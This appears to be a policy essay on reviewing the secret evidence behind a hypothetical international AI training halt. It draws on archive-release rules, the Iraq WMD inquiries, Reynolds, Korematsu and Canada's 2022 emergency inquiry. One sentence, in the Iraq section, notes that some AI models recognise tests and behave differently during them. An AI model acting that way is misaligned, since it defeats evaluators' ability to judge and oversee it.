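The CIA released 71 items from the daily briefings on the same day. *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (Kinnard, 2026) quotes a September 1998 warning that al-Qaeda "may fly an explosive-packed airplane into a US city". Another item, from that December, reported that members of Osama bin Laden's network had trained for hijackings. The Commission had printed the December item in its 2004 report, so it had been public for twenty-two years when the CIA released it.

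The Commission is an example of reviewers seeing evidence long before the public does. Its members drew on the secret briefings and published their conclusions within three years of the attacks, but the public could not compare those conclusions with the summary for another twenty-two years.

### Britain's rule and the files outside it

British departments must pass the records they select for permanent preservation to the National Archives within a set period, which Parliament cut from thirty years to twenty in 2010. The government phased in the change over ten years from 2013. A review led by the newspaper editor Paul Dacre had recommended fifteen years. A department that wants to keep a file longer must apply to a minister, who takes advice from a council that includes historians and archivists. The intelligence agencies have blanket permission to keep theirs. A file may stay closed even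 after it reaches the National Archives, because exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act can still apply.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the file exists. As Britain withdrew from its colonies, officials burned some papers and shipped others to London. Under instructions issued in 1961, they were not to leave behind anything that might embarrass the British government or expose intelligence sources. The Foreign Office stored about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies at Hanslope Park, a secure government site in Buckinghamshire. Under the thirty-year rule then in force, it should have dealt with most of them by the mid-1990s, but it left them out of the public catalogues.

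The files surfaced because a group of elderly Kenyans sued the British government over torture in its detention camps in the 1950s. The historian David Anderson gave the court evidence that officials had flown papers out of Nairobi shortly before independence, and in early 2011 the Foreign Office admitted that it had them. It moved the colonial files to the National Archives in batches in 2012 and 2013. In June 2013 the government agreed to pay about £20 million to more than 5,000 Kenyans.

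Anthony Cary, a retired diplomat who investigated for the Foreign Office, found that staff had been unsure whether the files counted as British public records. Some had accepted their predecessors' assurances that the files contained nothing important. The confusion may have been partly honest, but it was also convenient for the department.

A treaty body would find it harder to hide a whole archive, since several governments would know it had ordered a halt and would expect a file to exist. It could more easily omit documents from the file. The opening date would not apply to a raw test log kept in a laboratory's own storage, or to an email in which one analyst expressed doubts to another, just as it did not apply to the Kenyan papers.

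### France's list of events

France allows more for the fact that secrets age at different speeds. Its general limit for defence secrets is fifty years. A law of July 2021 lets four kinds of document stay closed longer, and ties each to an event:

| Subject of the document | Secrecy ends when |
|---|---|
| Layout of military sites, nuclear plants, large dams and similar installations | The site goes out of use |
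| Design and use of military equipment | The armed forces stop using it |
| Working methods and technical abilities of the intelligence services | They lose their operational value |
| Organisation and protection of the nuclear deterrent | The information loses its operational value |

Papers that could endanger an identifiable intelligence agent can stay sealed for up to one hundred years, and instructions for making weapons of mass destruction are never released.

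The law followed a dispute much like the American one. A government instruction had required officials to declassify each stamped document individually, even after fifty years had passed, which left historians waiting for papers they had a legal right to see. France's highest administrative court struck down the instruction in early July 2021. The new law made declassification automatic once the legal period ends, but it also made the end of that period uncertain for the four categories.

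Anyone can check whether a dam is still in use, but the service that uses an intelligence method decides whether it has "operational value". Historians objected that this exception could last indefinitely. A treaty that withheld the records of a dangerous biological test until a countermeasure existed would have the same weakness, unless someone other than the state that wants secrecy decided when that condition had been met. Setting a final date for release would also help, at least for the parts of the record that do not describe how to make anything.

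### Proposals for making the dates hold

Hathaway, a Yale law professor who once worked for the Pentagon's general counsel, wants the classification of all American secrets to expire after ten years, with fixed exceptions for nuclear weapons information and anything that identifies a living informant. An agency that wanted to keep something else secret would have to persuade an independent board that included historians, journalists, civil rights advocates and former officials. Requesters now have to fight for release, often for years. Hathaway expects that moving this burden to the agencies would lead the government to pay for enough reviewers.

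She chose ten years partly because the president in office when the secret was created would have left by then. She also points out that declassifying a document does not oblige anyone to publish it. People might still need to request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government could withhold some foreign exchanges or sources under other exemptions.

Garfinkel's objection applies to her plan as well. Someone would have to check every file for living informants, and many more papers are still sensitive after ten years than after twenty-five. The twenty-five-year rule also made release the default, and agencies disregarded it. Her answer depends on the board, which could refuse extensions that an agency reviewing its own papers never would. The plan looks more workable for a single file about an AI halt, with few pages and a known set of sources, than for the whole American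 government.

Goitein's 2018 proposals are more modest. Agencies would tag each document electronically so that the date marked on it triggered a compulsory review, and Congress would set aside money for the work. Harper suggests that agencies spend 10% as much on declassification as they do on secrecy. She also wants the National Archives to have the power to declassify other agencies' old records. It now has to send each record back to the agency that wrote it, which may send parts of it on to several others.

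Software could take over some of the reading. In a pilot that began in 2022, the State Department trained a program on its reviewers' past decisions and ran it on diplomatic cables that were almost twenty-five years old. The department reported that the program's decisions matched those of human reviewers at least 97% of the time, and officials thought it could save more than half of the reviewers' hours.

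That figure measures how often the program agreed with reviewers, not whether they were right. If reviewers keep too much secret, a program trained on their decisions will do the same. Goitein warned of a similar problem, that software that marks new documents would grow stricter over time because officials would correct it when it was too lenient but not when it was too strict. Serious errors are also possible even when the rate of agreement is high. On Garfinkel's forty-year-old papers, a program that released everything would have agreed with the reviewers more than 99% of the time while exposing every remaining secret.

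The CIA and other agencies demonstrated their own tools to the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2025, but the Board's annual report gives no error rates. A treaty body with one file to open would have less trouble with staff shortages. It would have more use for software that could search a laboratory's records for relevant papers missing from the file.

### Evidence that belongs to someone else

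Originator control, the supplier's veto over release, is a bigger obstacle for a treaty body than a shortage of staff. Intelligence services insist on it because the supplier knows which source is at risk and the recipient often does not. A service would share less if it feared its partner might publish the material.

A government that supplied a paper can still veto its release after the opening date, and can keep it closed by never answering the archivist's request for consent. If an international body's assessment draws on intelligence from three countries, its release may need consent from all three, even if the body's own staff wrote every word. The body can therefore promise to open only its own papers, and must request consent to open those that contain other governments' material.

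American law has nine exemptions that allow records to stay classified beyond twenty-five years. One covers information whose release would seriously harm relations with a foreign government. Another applies where a treaty or international agreement does not permit automatic or unilateral declassification. Since 2019, the appeals panel has required agencies that rely on the treaty exemption to cite the specific section of the agreement that prevents declassification.

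If the drafters of an AI treaty write an ordinary confidentiality clause that doesn't say when it ends, they will probably give American agencies a reason to keep the treaty's papers closed past twenty-five years. If they add a section allowing release after a set period, that reason should no longer apply, although the exemptions for intelligence sources and foreign relations still might.

The natural time to get a state's consent to later disclosure is when it hands over the evidence. For a memo it intercepted to count toward a halt, a state could have to agree that the memo would open in ten years unless a named outsider accepted that the source was still in danger. Some states would offer less evidence, but the treaty body would at least know from the start which parts of its case it could ever disclose.

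### What international bodies promise

The United Nations, NATO and the International Atomic Energy Agency all open some of their archives, under rather different rules.

| Body | When papers normally open | What can stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat | At twenty years, including papers marked "confidential" | Papers marked "strictly confidential", which officials review at twenty years and every five years after that |
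| NATO | From thirty years, once member states have reviewed them | Anything a member state is unwilling to release |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Generally at thirty years | Information from inspections, unless the state concerned agrees |

The UN rule is the most generous, but it works best for papers that the Secretariat's own staff wrote. NATO's members have a security agreement not to release each other's classified information without the originator's consent. The alliance did not open its archive to the public until 1999, fifty years after its founding, and it still needs its members' approval for each release. Any one of its more than thirty member governments can therefore hold up a document that all the others consider harmless.

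The International Atomic Energy Agency is the closest model for an AI treaty body, since it inspects sensitive sites and receives intelligence from states. Its standard safeguards agreement forbids it to publish what it learns through inspections, except for summaries that its board approves and the states concerned accept. The agency can also give the board more specific information, and its detailed reports on Iran become public because the board decides to release them. There is no comparable process for releasing the inspectors' underlying records, and the agreement sets no expiry date for the states' right to refuse publication.

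### The Iraq inspectors' archive

UN inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes between 1991 and 2003. The secret evidence in their files included papers describing how to make weapons and papers that governments' intelligence services had provided in confidence.

The inspectors had to decide who could read sensitive technical material long before anyone considered archiving it. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, received the whole text. The ten elected members, who had the same duty to judge whether Iraq was complying, received a much shorter version without the sensitive technical passages. Syria, one of the ten, objected.

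In June 2007 the UN Security Council closed its weapons inspection body for Iraq with Resolution 1762. It told the Secretary-General to keep strict control of information that could help weapons programmes and anything that states had supplied in confidence. The resolution set no date for opening either. The later Iraq inquiries based their conclusions about the war largely on national governments' papers, which those governments had the power to release.

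Shortly before their agency closed, the inspectors published a history of Iraq's weapons programmes that ran to more than a thousand pages, with the dangerous details removed. They could do this because the agency still employed people who understood the files and knew which passages were safe to publish. A treaty body could write the same kind of account while its testers were still on staff, and publish it long before the sealed file was due to open.

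## What came out when secret evidence was examined years later?

The Iraq war is the closest historical match for an international halt ordered on secret evidence, because American and British leaders used intelligence about a hidden weapons programme to persuade other states to act. Four inquiries, all of which reported after the invasion, examined much of that intelligence. Between them, they found that much of it was wrong and that British and Dutch ministers had made it sound more certain than it was. It was harder to settle whether the war had been a reasonable choice at the time. Two American legal disputes, over a plane crash and the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, give a better idea of what late disclosure can put right.

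### What leaders said before the war

Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wanted evidence partly for audiences abroad. In July 2002 he wrote to President Bush that the Americans would need evidence to build a coalition, though he had heard they thought it unnecessary, according to The Intercept's *Chilcot Report Tony Blair Told George W. Bush If We Win Quickly* (2016).

That September the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials who assess intelligence for ministers, agreed the text. Blair wrote in the foreword that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, was still producing chemical and biological weapons and trying to develop nuclear ones. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the American case to the UN Security Council,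 playing intercepted conversations and describing mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The main source on the laboratories was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had not let the Americans question. He later admitted inventing the story.

Most of the Security Council wanted to give the UN's inspectors more time. On 7 March the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear work. Blair told Parliament on 18 March that it was "palpably absurd" to think Saddam had decided to destroy his weapons, and MPs voted 412 to 149 for war. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had got rid of most of its weapons capability in 1991, although Saddam had hoped to rebuild it. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) recounts all this in its report's summary.

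### What the four inquiries could see

| Inquiry | Time taken | What it examined | What it did not judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler review (UK) | Five months, to July 2004 | British intelligence on Iraqi weapons | The wider decision to go to war |
| Robb–Silberman commission (US) | Almost fourteen months, to March 2005 | American intelligence on Iraq and several other countries | How politicians used the intelligence |
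| Davids committee (Netherlands) | Ten months, to January 2010 | Dutch decisions from summer 2002 to summer 2003 | Political responsibility, which it left to parliament |
| Chilcot inquiry (UK) | Seven years, to July 2016 | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 | Whether the war was legal |

Politicians whose decisions were in question set up the first three inquiries. Blair's government had defeated three House of Commons motions for an independent inquiry, and he agreed to one only when Bush announced his. Both leaders limited what their inquiries could examine. Silberman said his commission had no authority to consider how policymakers had used the intelligence, according to The Vindicator's *Intelligence Report*. John Chilcot, a retired civil servant who sat on the Butler review before leading his own inquiry, thought Butler's terms of reference had left many questions unanswered.

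Jan Peter Balkenende, who was Dutch prime minister during the invasion of Iraq and in 2009, resisted a parliamentary inquiry and offered a committee instead. But he let its chairman, Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, choose the other members. Statewatch's *Dutch Iraq inquiry a slap on the wrist for the government* reported that Davids picked some opponents of the war and others who were more hawkish. Davids said ministers and civil servants had cooperated fully (DutchNews.nl's *UN resolution ‘not a mandate for Iraq invasion’* (2010)).

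Chilcot had the widest access. The government promised to show him any document he asked for, and he told MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) that it had kept the promise. His inquiry heard more than 150 witnesses and received over 150,000 documents. According to SBS's *The Chilcot report in numbers*, it took 2,578 days from announcement to publication, although the government had first hoped for a report within about a year. Chilcot told the MPs that a reliable account of nine years' involvement in Iraq could not be produced to a tight deadline.

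The Chilcot inquiry covered nine years, from the first talk of military action to the departure of British troops. A year-long AI halt would leave far fewer papers, so Butler's five-month review is a better guide to how long a review of the evidence would take, provided that somebody else examines the politics.

### Was the intelligence wrong?

In the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), Silberman, Robb and their colleagues said American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. They blamed poor intelligence collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. They found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and concluded that analysts had believed what they told the president.

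Butler reached a similar view of the British material. *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004) reported that some of it came from untried informants and that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had already withdrawn claims that Iraq had recently produced biological agents. Two months after Butler published, MI6 withdrew a significant proportion of the intelligence behind the dossier, so his report was out of date by the autumn. Reviewers who examine an AI halt in its first year would run the same risk, so they should probably be required to reopen their findings if a supplier of evidence later withdraws it.

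The Dutch findings are particularly relevant to governments that would have to obey a halt based on other countries' evidence. The two Dutch intelligence services had little information of their own about Iraqi weapons and relied on UN inspectors and foreign services, according to the committee's English conclusions, which a Hungarian international law blog reposted as *holland irak vizsgalobizottsag* (2010). In the invented halt, five governments might each announce that their own experts agreed with the treaty body when all five had read a summary of the same intercepted memo. Reviewers could discover this only by tracing each assessment back to its source.

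Later reviewers would also have to look for questions that nobody asked at the time. The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor the officials making policy had examined the possibility that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When inspectors found nothing, analysts took it as evidence of concealment. An AI treaty body could make a similar mistake. Some models can recognise tests and behave differently during them, so an evaluator who already believes a model is dangerous could treat a test that finds no harmful behaviour as proof that the behaviour is hidden.

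All four inquiries had a great advantage because soldiers and experts had by then searched Iraq. The reviewers of a halt might have even better evidence on the biological test, because if somebody has kept the model, they could repeat the test or run a larger one with real novices. They could also compare the intercepted memo with the laboratory's own copy. But they could not check a prediction about the next, larger model, because the halt would have stopped anyone from training it.

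### Was it overstated?

Reviewers can prove overstatement more easily than error, because they need only compare what the agencies wrote with what leaders told the public. Butler found that the dossier and Blair's language may have led readers to think the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was, RFE/RL (2004) reported. The dossier omitted warnings about the limits of the intelligence. Butler also thought it should not have included its most famous claim, that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes. But he found no evidence of deliberate distortion or "culpable negligence", according to DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004).

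Chilcot compared what Blair wrote with the body of the dossier almost line by line. Blair had written that the intelligence established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The body of the dossier referred to the production of chemical and biological agents and to the means of delivering them, but did not say that Iraq had continued to produce weapons. It also made clear that Iraq could not build a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. Chilcot's team concluded that the committee should have told Blair he was going too far. They said this criticism did "not rely on hindsight", since anyone could have compared the two texts in September 2002.

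The American and Dutch evidence showed much the same pattern. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the president's daily briefings used what the WMD Commission called "attention-grabbing headlines" and kept repeating doubtful data. The Dutch intelligence services were more cautious than the ministers who spoke to parliament. Willibrord Davids, who led the Dutch inquiry, said that the government had used the services' information selectively (The Irish Times' *Dutch backed an 'illegal' Iraq invasion, inquiry finds*).

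A treaty body could make this check before any other, because reviewers wouldn't need to wait to find out whether the model was really dangerous. In the first week, they could compare the announcement with the secret assessment and report whether the announcement had left out any important doubts, without revealing the memo or the test.

### Was the decision reasonable on what was known?

A reviewer who knows that a halted model was harmless will probably underestimate how frightening the evidence looked when the decision was made. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who had learned the outcome rated it as more likely than other students did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

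Courts have judged decisions on the facts as they appeared to the decision-maker at the time. The best-known example is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to lay waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary. This standard is lenient towards decision-makers, and it did not help the Norwegians whose homes his soldiers had burned.

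Jack Straw, who was foreign secretary in 2003, defended the war on similar grounds. In October 2004 he told MPs that he did not accept, "even with hindsight", that the government had been wrong to act as it did in the circumstances. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and most Western intelligence services thought it still had some weapons.

The Iraq Inquiry gave three answers to this defence. First, Robin Cook, a minister with access to the same information, had drawn a different conclusion and resigned the day before the vote, saying that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense. Second, the UN inspectors' reports in February and March 2003 should have led to a formal reassessment, but none took place. Third, war was not a last resort, because inspections could have continued.

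Cook's resignation is the weakest of these points, because one dissenter does not make everyone else unreasonable. The lack of a reassessment is a much stronger point, because a belief that was reasonable in September may no longer be reasonable in March, after inspectors have spent months looking. Reviewers of an AI halt should likewise judge each renewal on the evidence available on that date, since a treaty body could have been right to stop training at first but wrong to extend the halt six months later.

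A review's verdict can also depend on whose knowledge it examines. Specialists in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff doubted some of the dossier's firmer claims, and two put their reservations in writing. Chilcot found no evidence that other members of the Joint Intelligence Committee knew about these notes. MI6 had also failed to show the specialists a report that influenced the dossier. Blair could therefore have acted reasonably on what reached him while the government as a whole did not. Reviewers of a halt should ask what the treaty body's staff knew as well as what the council members had read. Otherwise, officials could protect their leaders by not passing on bad news.

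The evidence for a halt can often turn out to be wrong without anyone having made a bad decision. Suppose the treaty body orders a halt whenever it sees a one-in-five chance that a model could help cause a catastrophe. If its estimates are sound and most cases are close to that threshold, about four halts in five will prove unnecessary. That might still be a sensible policy, but it would look like a scandal if the treaty body had told everyone each time that the danger was certain.

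The Davids committee found that the invasion of Iraq had no sound mandate in international law, a finding that did not depend on whether the weapons existed. Similarly, a treaty body could have good evidence for an AI halt and still exceed its powers by ordering one. A reviewer could judge this without the secret file, unless the limits of those powers depended on what the evidence showed.

### The fights over publication

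Being allowed to read a document did not give the inquiries the right to publish it. For ten years, the British government resisted publishing the minutes of two Cabinet meetings from the week before the invasion. The first request for them, under the Freedom of Information Act, came in December 2006. The Information Commissioner, the official who enforces the act, ordered the release of most of the text in 2008, and a tribunal largely upheld that decision by two votes to one in January 2009.

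A month later Straw, by then justice secretary, issued the first ministerial veto under the act. He said disclosure would do too much "damage" to democracy (Press Gazette's *Jack Straw blocks FoI release of Iraq war cabinet minutes* (2009)). He had been a leading participant in both meetings, and *UK Justice Minister Jack Straw Vetoes the Release of Pre-Iraq Cabinet Minutes* (2009), on freedominfo.org, drew attention to the conflict of interest.

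The requester, Chris Lamb, tried again in 2011 after a change of government, and the Commissioner again ordered disclosure. In July 2012 the attorney general, Dominic Grieve, issued a second veto. The conflict of interest doesn't explain this veto, because Grieve had played no part in the 2003 decision and belonged to a different party. He argued that ministers most need confidentiality when they discuss very controversial matters. The Information Commissioner's *Ministerial veto on disclosure of parts of the minutes of Cabinet meetings* (2012) replied that the public also most needs the record on those matters. The government had promised to use its veto only in exceptional cases, but if every momentous decision counted as exceptional, the most important minutes would always be withheld.

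Chilcot's inquiry published the minutes of the second meeting and an extract from those of the first thirteen years after ministers met. It also had to fight for permission to publish Blair's notes to Bush. In January 2011 Chilcot said he was "disappointed" that Gus O'Donnell, the head of the civil service, had refused permission (History News Network's *Sir John Chilcot 'disappointed' over ban on disclosing secret talks*). Chilcot had pointed out that Blair, Bush and two of Blair's aides had already described some of the discussions in their memoirs (Gulf Times' *Blair Bush notes will remain secret*).

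The two sides did not agree on principles until May 2014, or on the details until that September. This delayed Maxwellisation, in which British inquiries normally show people the draft passages that criticise them and let them respond. Chilcot had hoped to start it in October 2013, but he would not share criticisms until he knew which evidence he could publish to support them. The dispute accounts for perhaps a year of the delay, and Chilcot conceded that he had also underestimated the work of analysing the documents. The BBC's *Chilcot report* noted that Blair's notes were published without Bush's replies.

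Reviewers of an AI halt could avoid some of this if their mandate set a deadline for settling disputes over publication and named the person who would settle them. They would still need consent from any state whose intelligence they wanted to quote.

### The accident report in United States v. Reynolds

In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the thirteen people on board died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying its release would harm national security, and would not let the trial judge read it even in private. The judge ruled for the widows and awarded them $225,000.

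In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Six justices held that the government could withhold evidence if disclosure posed a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, and that a judge did not always have to look at the document to decide. None of the justices read the report. The widows settled for $170,000. The ruling became the basis of the modern state secrets privilege, which American officials have used ever since to keep evidence out of court.

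The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, came across it in 2000. The report described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew and missing heat shields that the Air Force had ordered for that type of aircraft. It contained little, if anything, about the secret equipment.

The families went back to court, arguing that officials had deceived the justices. The Supreme Court declined to hear them in 2003, and a federal appeals court rejected a new suit in 2005. To reopen a civil judgment after so long, the families had to prove that an officer of the court had deliberately committed fraud. The appeals judges thought the Air Force's statements could reasonably have meant that details of the B-29 itself were sensitive, which was plausible early in the Cold War. They also stressed that judgments must eventually be final.

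The accident report was strong evidence of negligence and raised serious doubts about the claim of secrecy. But fifty years later, the families needed to prove what officials had been thinking when they made that claim, and the report was no evidence of that.

### The records behind Korematsu and Hirabayashi

In 1942 the US Army began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, defied a curfew and refused to report for removal. Fred Korematsu, a welder from Oakland, stayed in the area illegally. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld Hirabayashi's conviction for breaking the curfew, and in 1944 it upheld Korematsu's for remaining. In both cases it accepted the government's argument that the measures were a military necessity.

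Government lawyers had reason to doubt that argument. General John DeWitt, who ordered the removal, claimed that Japanese Americans had been signalling to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated and found no support for this. A naval intelligence officer had advised that the government could deal with the few disloyal people individually. Edward Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer, warned his superior that keeping this advice from the court "might approximate the suppression of evidence".

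In the first version of his own report, DeWitt wrote that nobody could reliably separate the loyal from the disloyal, however much time they had. The War Department wanted to argue that there had been too little time for individual hearings, so officials rewrote the passage and burned the earlier copies. In 1982, Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher whom the government had interned as a teenager, found a surviving copy in the National Archives. Around the same time, the legal historian Peter Irons found the memos in which Justice Department lawyers had objected.

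Korematsu and Hirabayashi challenged their convictions through coram nobis, a procedure that lets a court correct a criminal conviction based on a fundamental error, even after the sentence is over. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and an appeals court cleared Hirabayashi of both his convictions in 1987.

They had several advantages over the Reynolds families. They could use coram nobis, which is still available in criminal cases but which American federal courts abolished for civil ones. In Korematsu's case, the government did not defend the conviction, though it tried to avoid a ruling on its conduct. Most importantly, the surviving memos recorded what the lawyers had known and when. The sealed file of an AI halt should therefore contain drafts and written objections as well as the final assessment, because a later court may need to know whether officials made an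 honest mistake.

### What late disclosure repaired

Clearing their names did not undo the Supreme Court's rulings, and the court did not repudiate its Korematsu decision until 2018. Internees also did not get back the years they had spent in the camps, or the farms and businesses their families had sold for very little. A group of former internees sued for these losses in 1983, but the courts eventually dismissed the case because the time limit had run out. In 1988 Congress approved an apology and $20,000 for each surviving internee. About 82,000 people received payments, but the heirs of those who had already died got nothing.

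The Iraq inquiries mostly changed how governments work. Blair told MPs that he accepted Butler's conclusions in full (Hansard, 2004). He promised to use formal cabinet committee meetings, and his successors did the same, according to the Institute for Government's *Chilcot report system under strain*. The Dutch response was more grudging. Balkenende at first appeared to dismiss most of Davids's findings, which nearly broke up his coalition. The cabinet admitted mistakes only in February 2010 (DutchNews.nl, *Cabinet admits Iraq war mistakes*, 2010).

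These findings came too late to do much for the people who had died. MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) reports that the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis by the time British combat forces left in 2009. Cook, whose doubts proved largely right, died eleven years before Chilcot reported.

The inquiries didn't restore trust in secret evidence. The Iraq Inquiry warned that the dossier's reputation might make it harder for future governments to win support for action based on intelligence. A treaty body that exaggerated the evidence for its first halt could similarly struggle to win support for a second, even if the second danger were real.

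### Which costs of a halt could be reversed

Suppose reviewers open the file on the invented halt and find that the memo was a forgery and the biological test was badly designed. They could do more about it than Butler could about the war, because members can lift a halt the same day. What companies and the public lost in the meantime is harder to restore:

| Cost of the mistaken halt | What could be done later |
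|---|---|
| Idle chips, broken contracts and lost wages | Pay compensation |
| False suspicion of the laboratory named in the memo | Publish a correction with the evidence |
| Criminal convictions for training during the halt | Quash them, if national law allows old cases to be reopened |
| A company that went bankrupt, or lost its lead to a rival that cheated | Pay its owners, though this would not bring back the company or its lead |
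| Medical advances that arrived a year late | Nothing for patients who died in the meantime |
| Deaths in an attack on a suspected data centre | Pay the families, as after any wrongful death |

If the treaty body had to pay compensation only when it had acted unreasonably, a company ruined by an honest mistake would get nothing, much like the Norwegians whose homes Rendulic destroyed. Officials would also have a financial reason to keep the file secret, as the Air Force did with its accident report. A fund that paid for proven losses regardless of fault would avoid both problems, but it would be expensive. Member states would have to pay into it before the first halt, when they might still expect to claim from it themselves.

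Without such a fund, claimants might have no way to get compensation, because international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' case on grounds of immunity. The UN apologised in 2016 and announced a $400 million plan to help, but its members contributed only a small part of it.

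If companies had three years to bring a claim and the file stayed sealed for ten, they would lose the right to claim before they saw the evidence. The treaty could instead start the three years when the file opens. It could also require each member to let people reopen convictions and settlements that depended on the secret evidence, without making them prove deliberate fraud, as the Reynolds families had to.

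The opposite mistake, failing to halt a dangerous model, may be harder to discover. A treaty body might read the memo and the test, decide against a halt and announce nothing, so nobody outside would know there was a decision to review. If the model then helped someone start an epidemic, compensation would be little use. The treaty should therefore require a sealed file whenever the council considers a halt, even if it votes against one.

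## Does a review required in advance work better?

Tony Blair could choose whether to hold an inquiry into the Iraq intelligence, whereas Canadian law requires the government to hold one after any declared national emergency and put the report before Parliament within a year. Canada has held one such inquiry, after the protests of 2022, and two courts later contradicted its main conclusion. The World Health Organization (WHO) also faced an early review after it declared an influenza pandemic in 2009 on the advice of experts it refused to name. Canada's rules are much stricter, but WHO is more like an AI treaty body because it depends on governments that can refuse to cooperate.

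### Canada's rule

Canada's Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which governments had used to detain people without trial. Cabinet can declare an emergency by itself, but it must explain its reasons to both houses of Parliament within seven sitting days, and Parliament can revoke the declaration at any time.

Section 63 of Canada's *Emergencies Act*, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, gives the government sixty days after an emergency ends to start an inquiry into what led to the declaration and what officials did under it. The report must reach both houses of Parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end. The section does not specify who should lead the inquiry, which documents they may read or what test they should apply.

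The Act also has a much faster check on secret orders. If the government exempts an emergency order from publication, it must send the order within two days to a committee of MPs and senators sworn to secrecy. The committee then has thirty days to revoke or amend the order, according to the text published by the Department of Justice Canada (2022). The inquiry has no such power. In 2022 the government published its emergency orders, so this part of the Act remains untested.

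### The 2022 emergency

For about three weeks in early 2022, protesters, many of them objecting to COVID-19 restrictions, filled central Ottawa with trucks. Others blocked border crossings. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government declared the first emergency under Canada's Emergencies Act. The government prohibited some assemblies and directed banks to freeze protesters' assets. It revoked the declaration nine days later.

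The government created the Public Order Emergency Commission on 25 April, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Qs & As* (2024). The sixtieth day had fallen on a Sunday, so this was effectively the last day the law allowed. The government also chose the commissioner, the Ontario appeal judge Paul Rouleau, and wrote his terms of reference. These required him to examine the circumstances of the declaration in general and listed five specific subjects, none of them directly about Cabinet's own reasoning: the convoy's organisation, its funding, disinformation, the economic effects of the blockades and the police response.

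Rouleau therefore had to decide for himself whether to judge the declaration at all. Some participants told him that only a court could rule on its legality, and Goldenberg made a similar argument in the Manitoba Law Journal. Rouleau replied that nobody had ever used or interpreted the Act before, so he could hardly assess the circumstances without considering what it required (CTV News, *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*).

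Commissioner Paul Rouleau released more than 2,000 pages on 17 February 2023, after 298 days of work. This was three days before the deadline given on the Public Order Emergency Commission's *Final Report* (2023) page. Chilcot took seven years, but he had a far longer period to cover and no statutory deadline.

### What the commission could read

Rouleau's lawyers had security clearances and could read classified documents. The government also waived Cabinet confidence, the rule that keeps ministers' deliberations secret, for the papers ministers had in front of them when they made the decision. Canadian governments had agreed to such a waiver only three times before.

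The public saw much less than the commission did. The Privy Council Office (2024), the department that supports the prime minister, told Parliament that the commission had received 16,632 secret and 372 top secret documents that it did not share with the public or the 22 parties in the hearings. The parties could see 7,372 government files, and about 4,000 government items were published as exhibits. The commission's records of historical value will go to the national archives, but the Privy Council Office did not say when they will open. Anyone who wants to see a restricted record will have to request it.

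Even Rouleau, who could check the facts that Cabinet had relied on, never saw the government's legal advice on how the Emergencies Act applied to them. The Act borrows its definition of a security threat from the law that governs CSIS, Canada's domestic intelligence service. David Vigneault, the head of CSIS, had concluded that the protests did not meet that definition, but he still advised Trudeau to declare the emergency because government lawyers had told him that the same words could be read more broadly under the Emergencies Act. CKPG Today's *Rouleau report addresses six questions raised during Emergencies Act hearings* (2023) noted that the government kept the lawyers' opinion secret, citing lawyer-client privilege, and that the eight ministers who testified did not disclose it either.

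He nevertheless concluded that Cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe there was a national emergency, and that it had met the Act's "very high threshold". He reached this view reluctantly, because he did "not consider the factual basis for it to be overwhelming", and he accepted that reasonable, informed people could disagree. He also criticised the asset freezes because people who had left the protests had no clear way to get their accounts unfrozen.

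### The courts disagree

Civil liberties groups had meanwhile challenged the declaration in court. In January 2024 Richard Mosley, a Federal Court judge, ruled that no national emergency had justified it. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld his decision two years later, finding that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority. The court found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe there was a security threat as the Act defines it, or that existing laws could not deal with the protests. It also found that the emergency measures had violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches.

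The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal in the case, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). It has not yet ruled.

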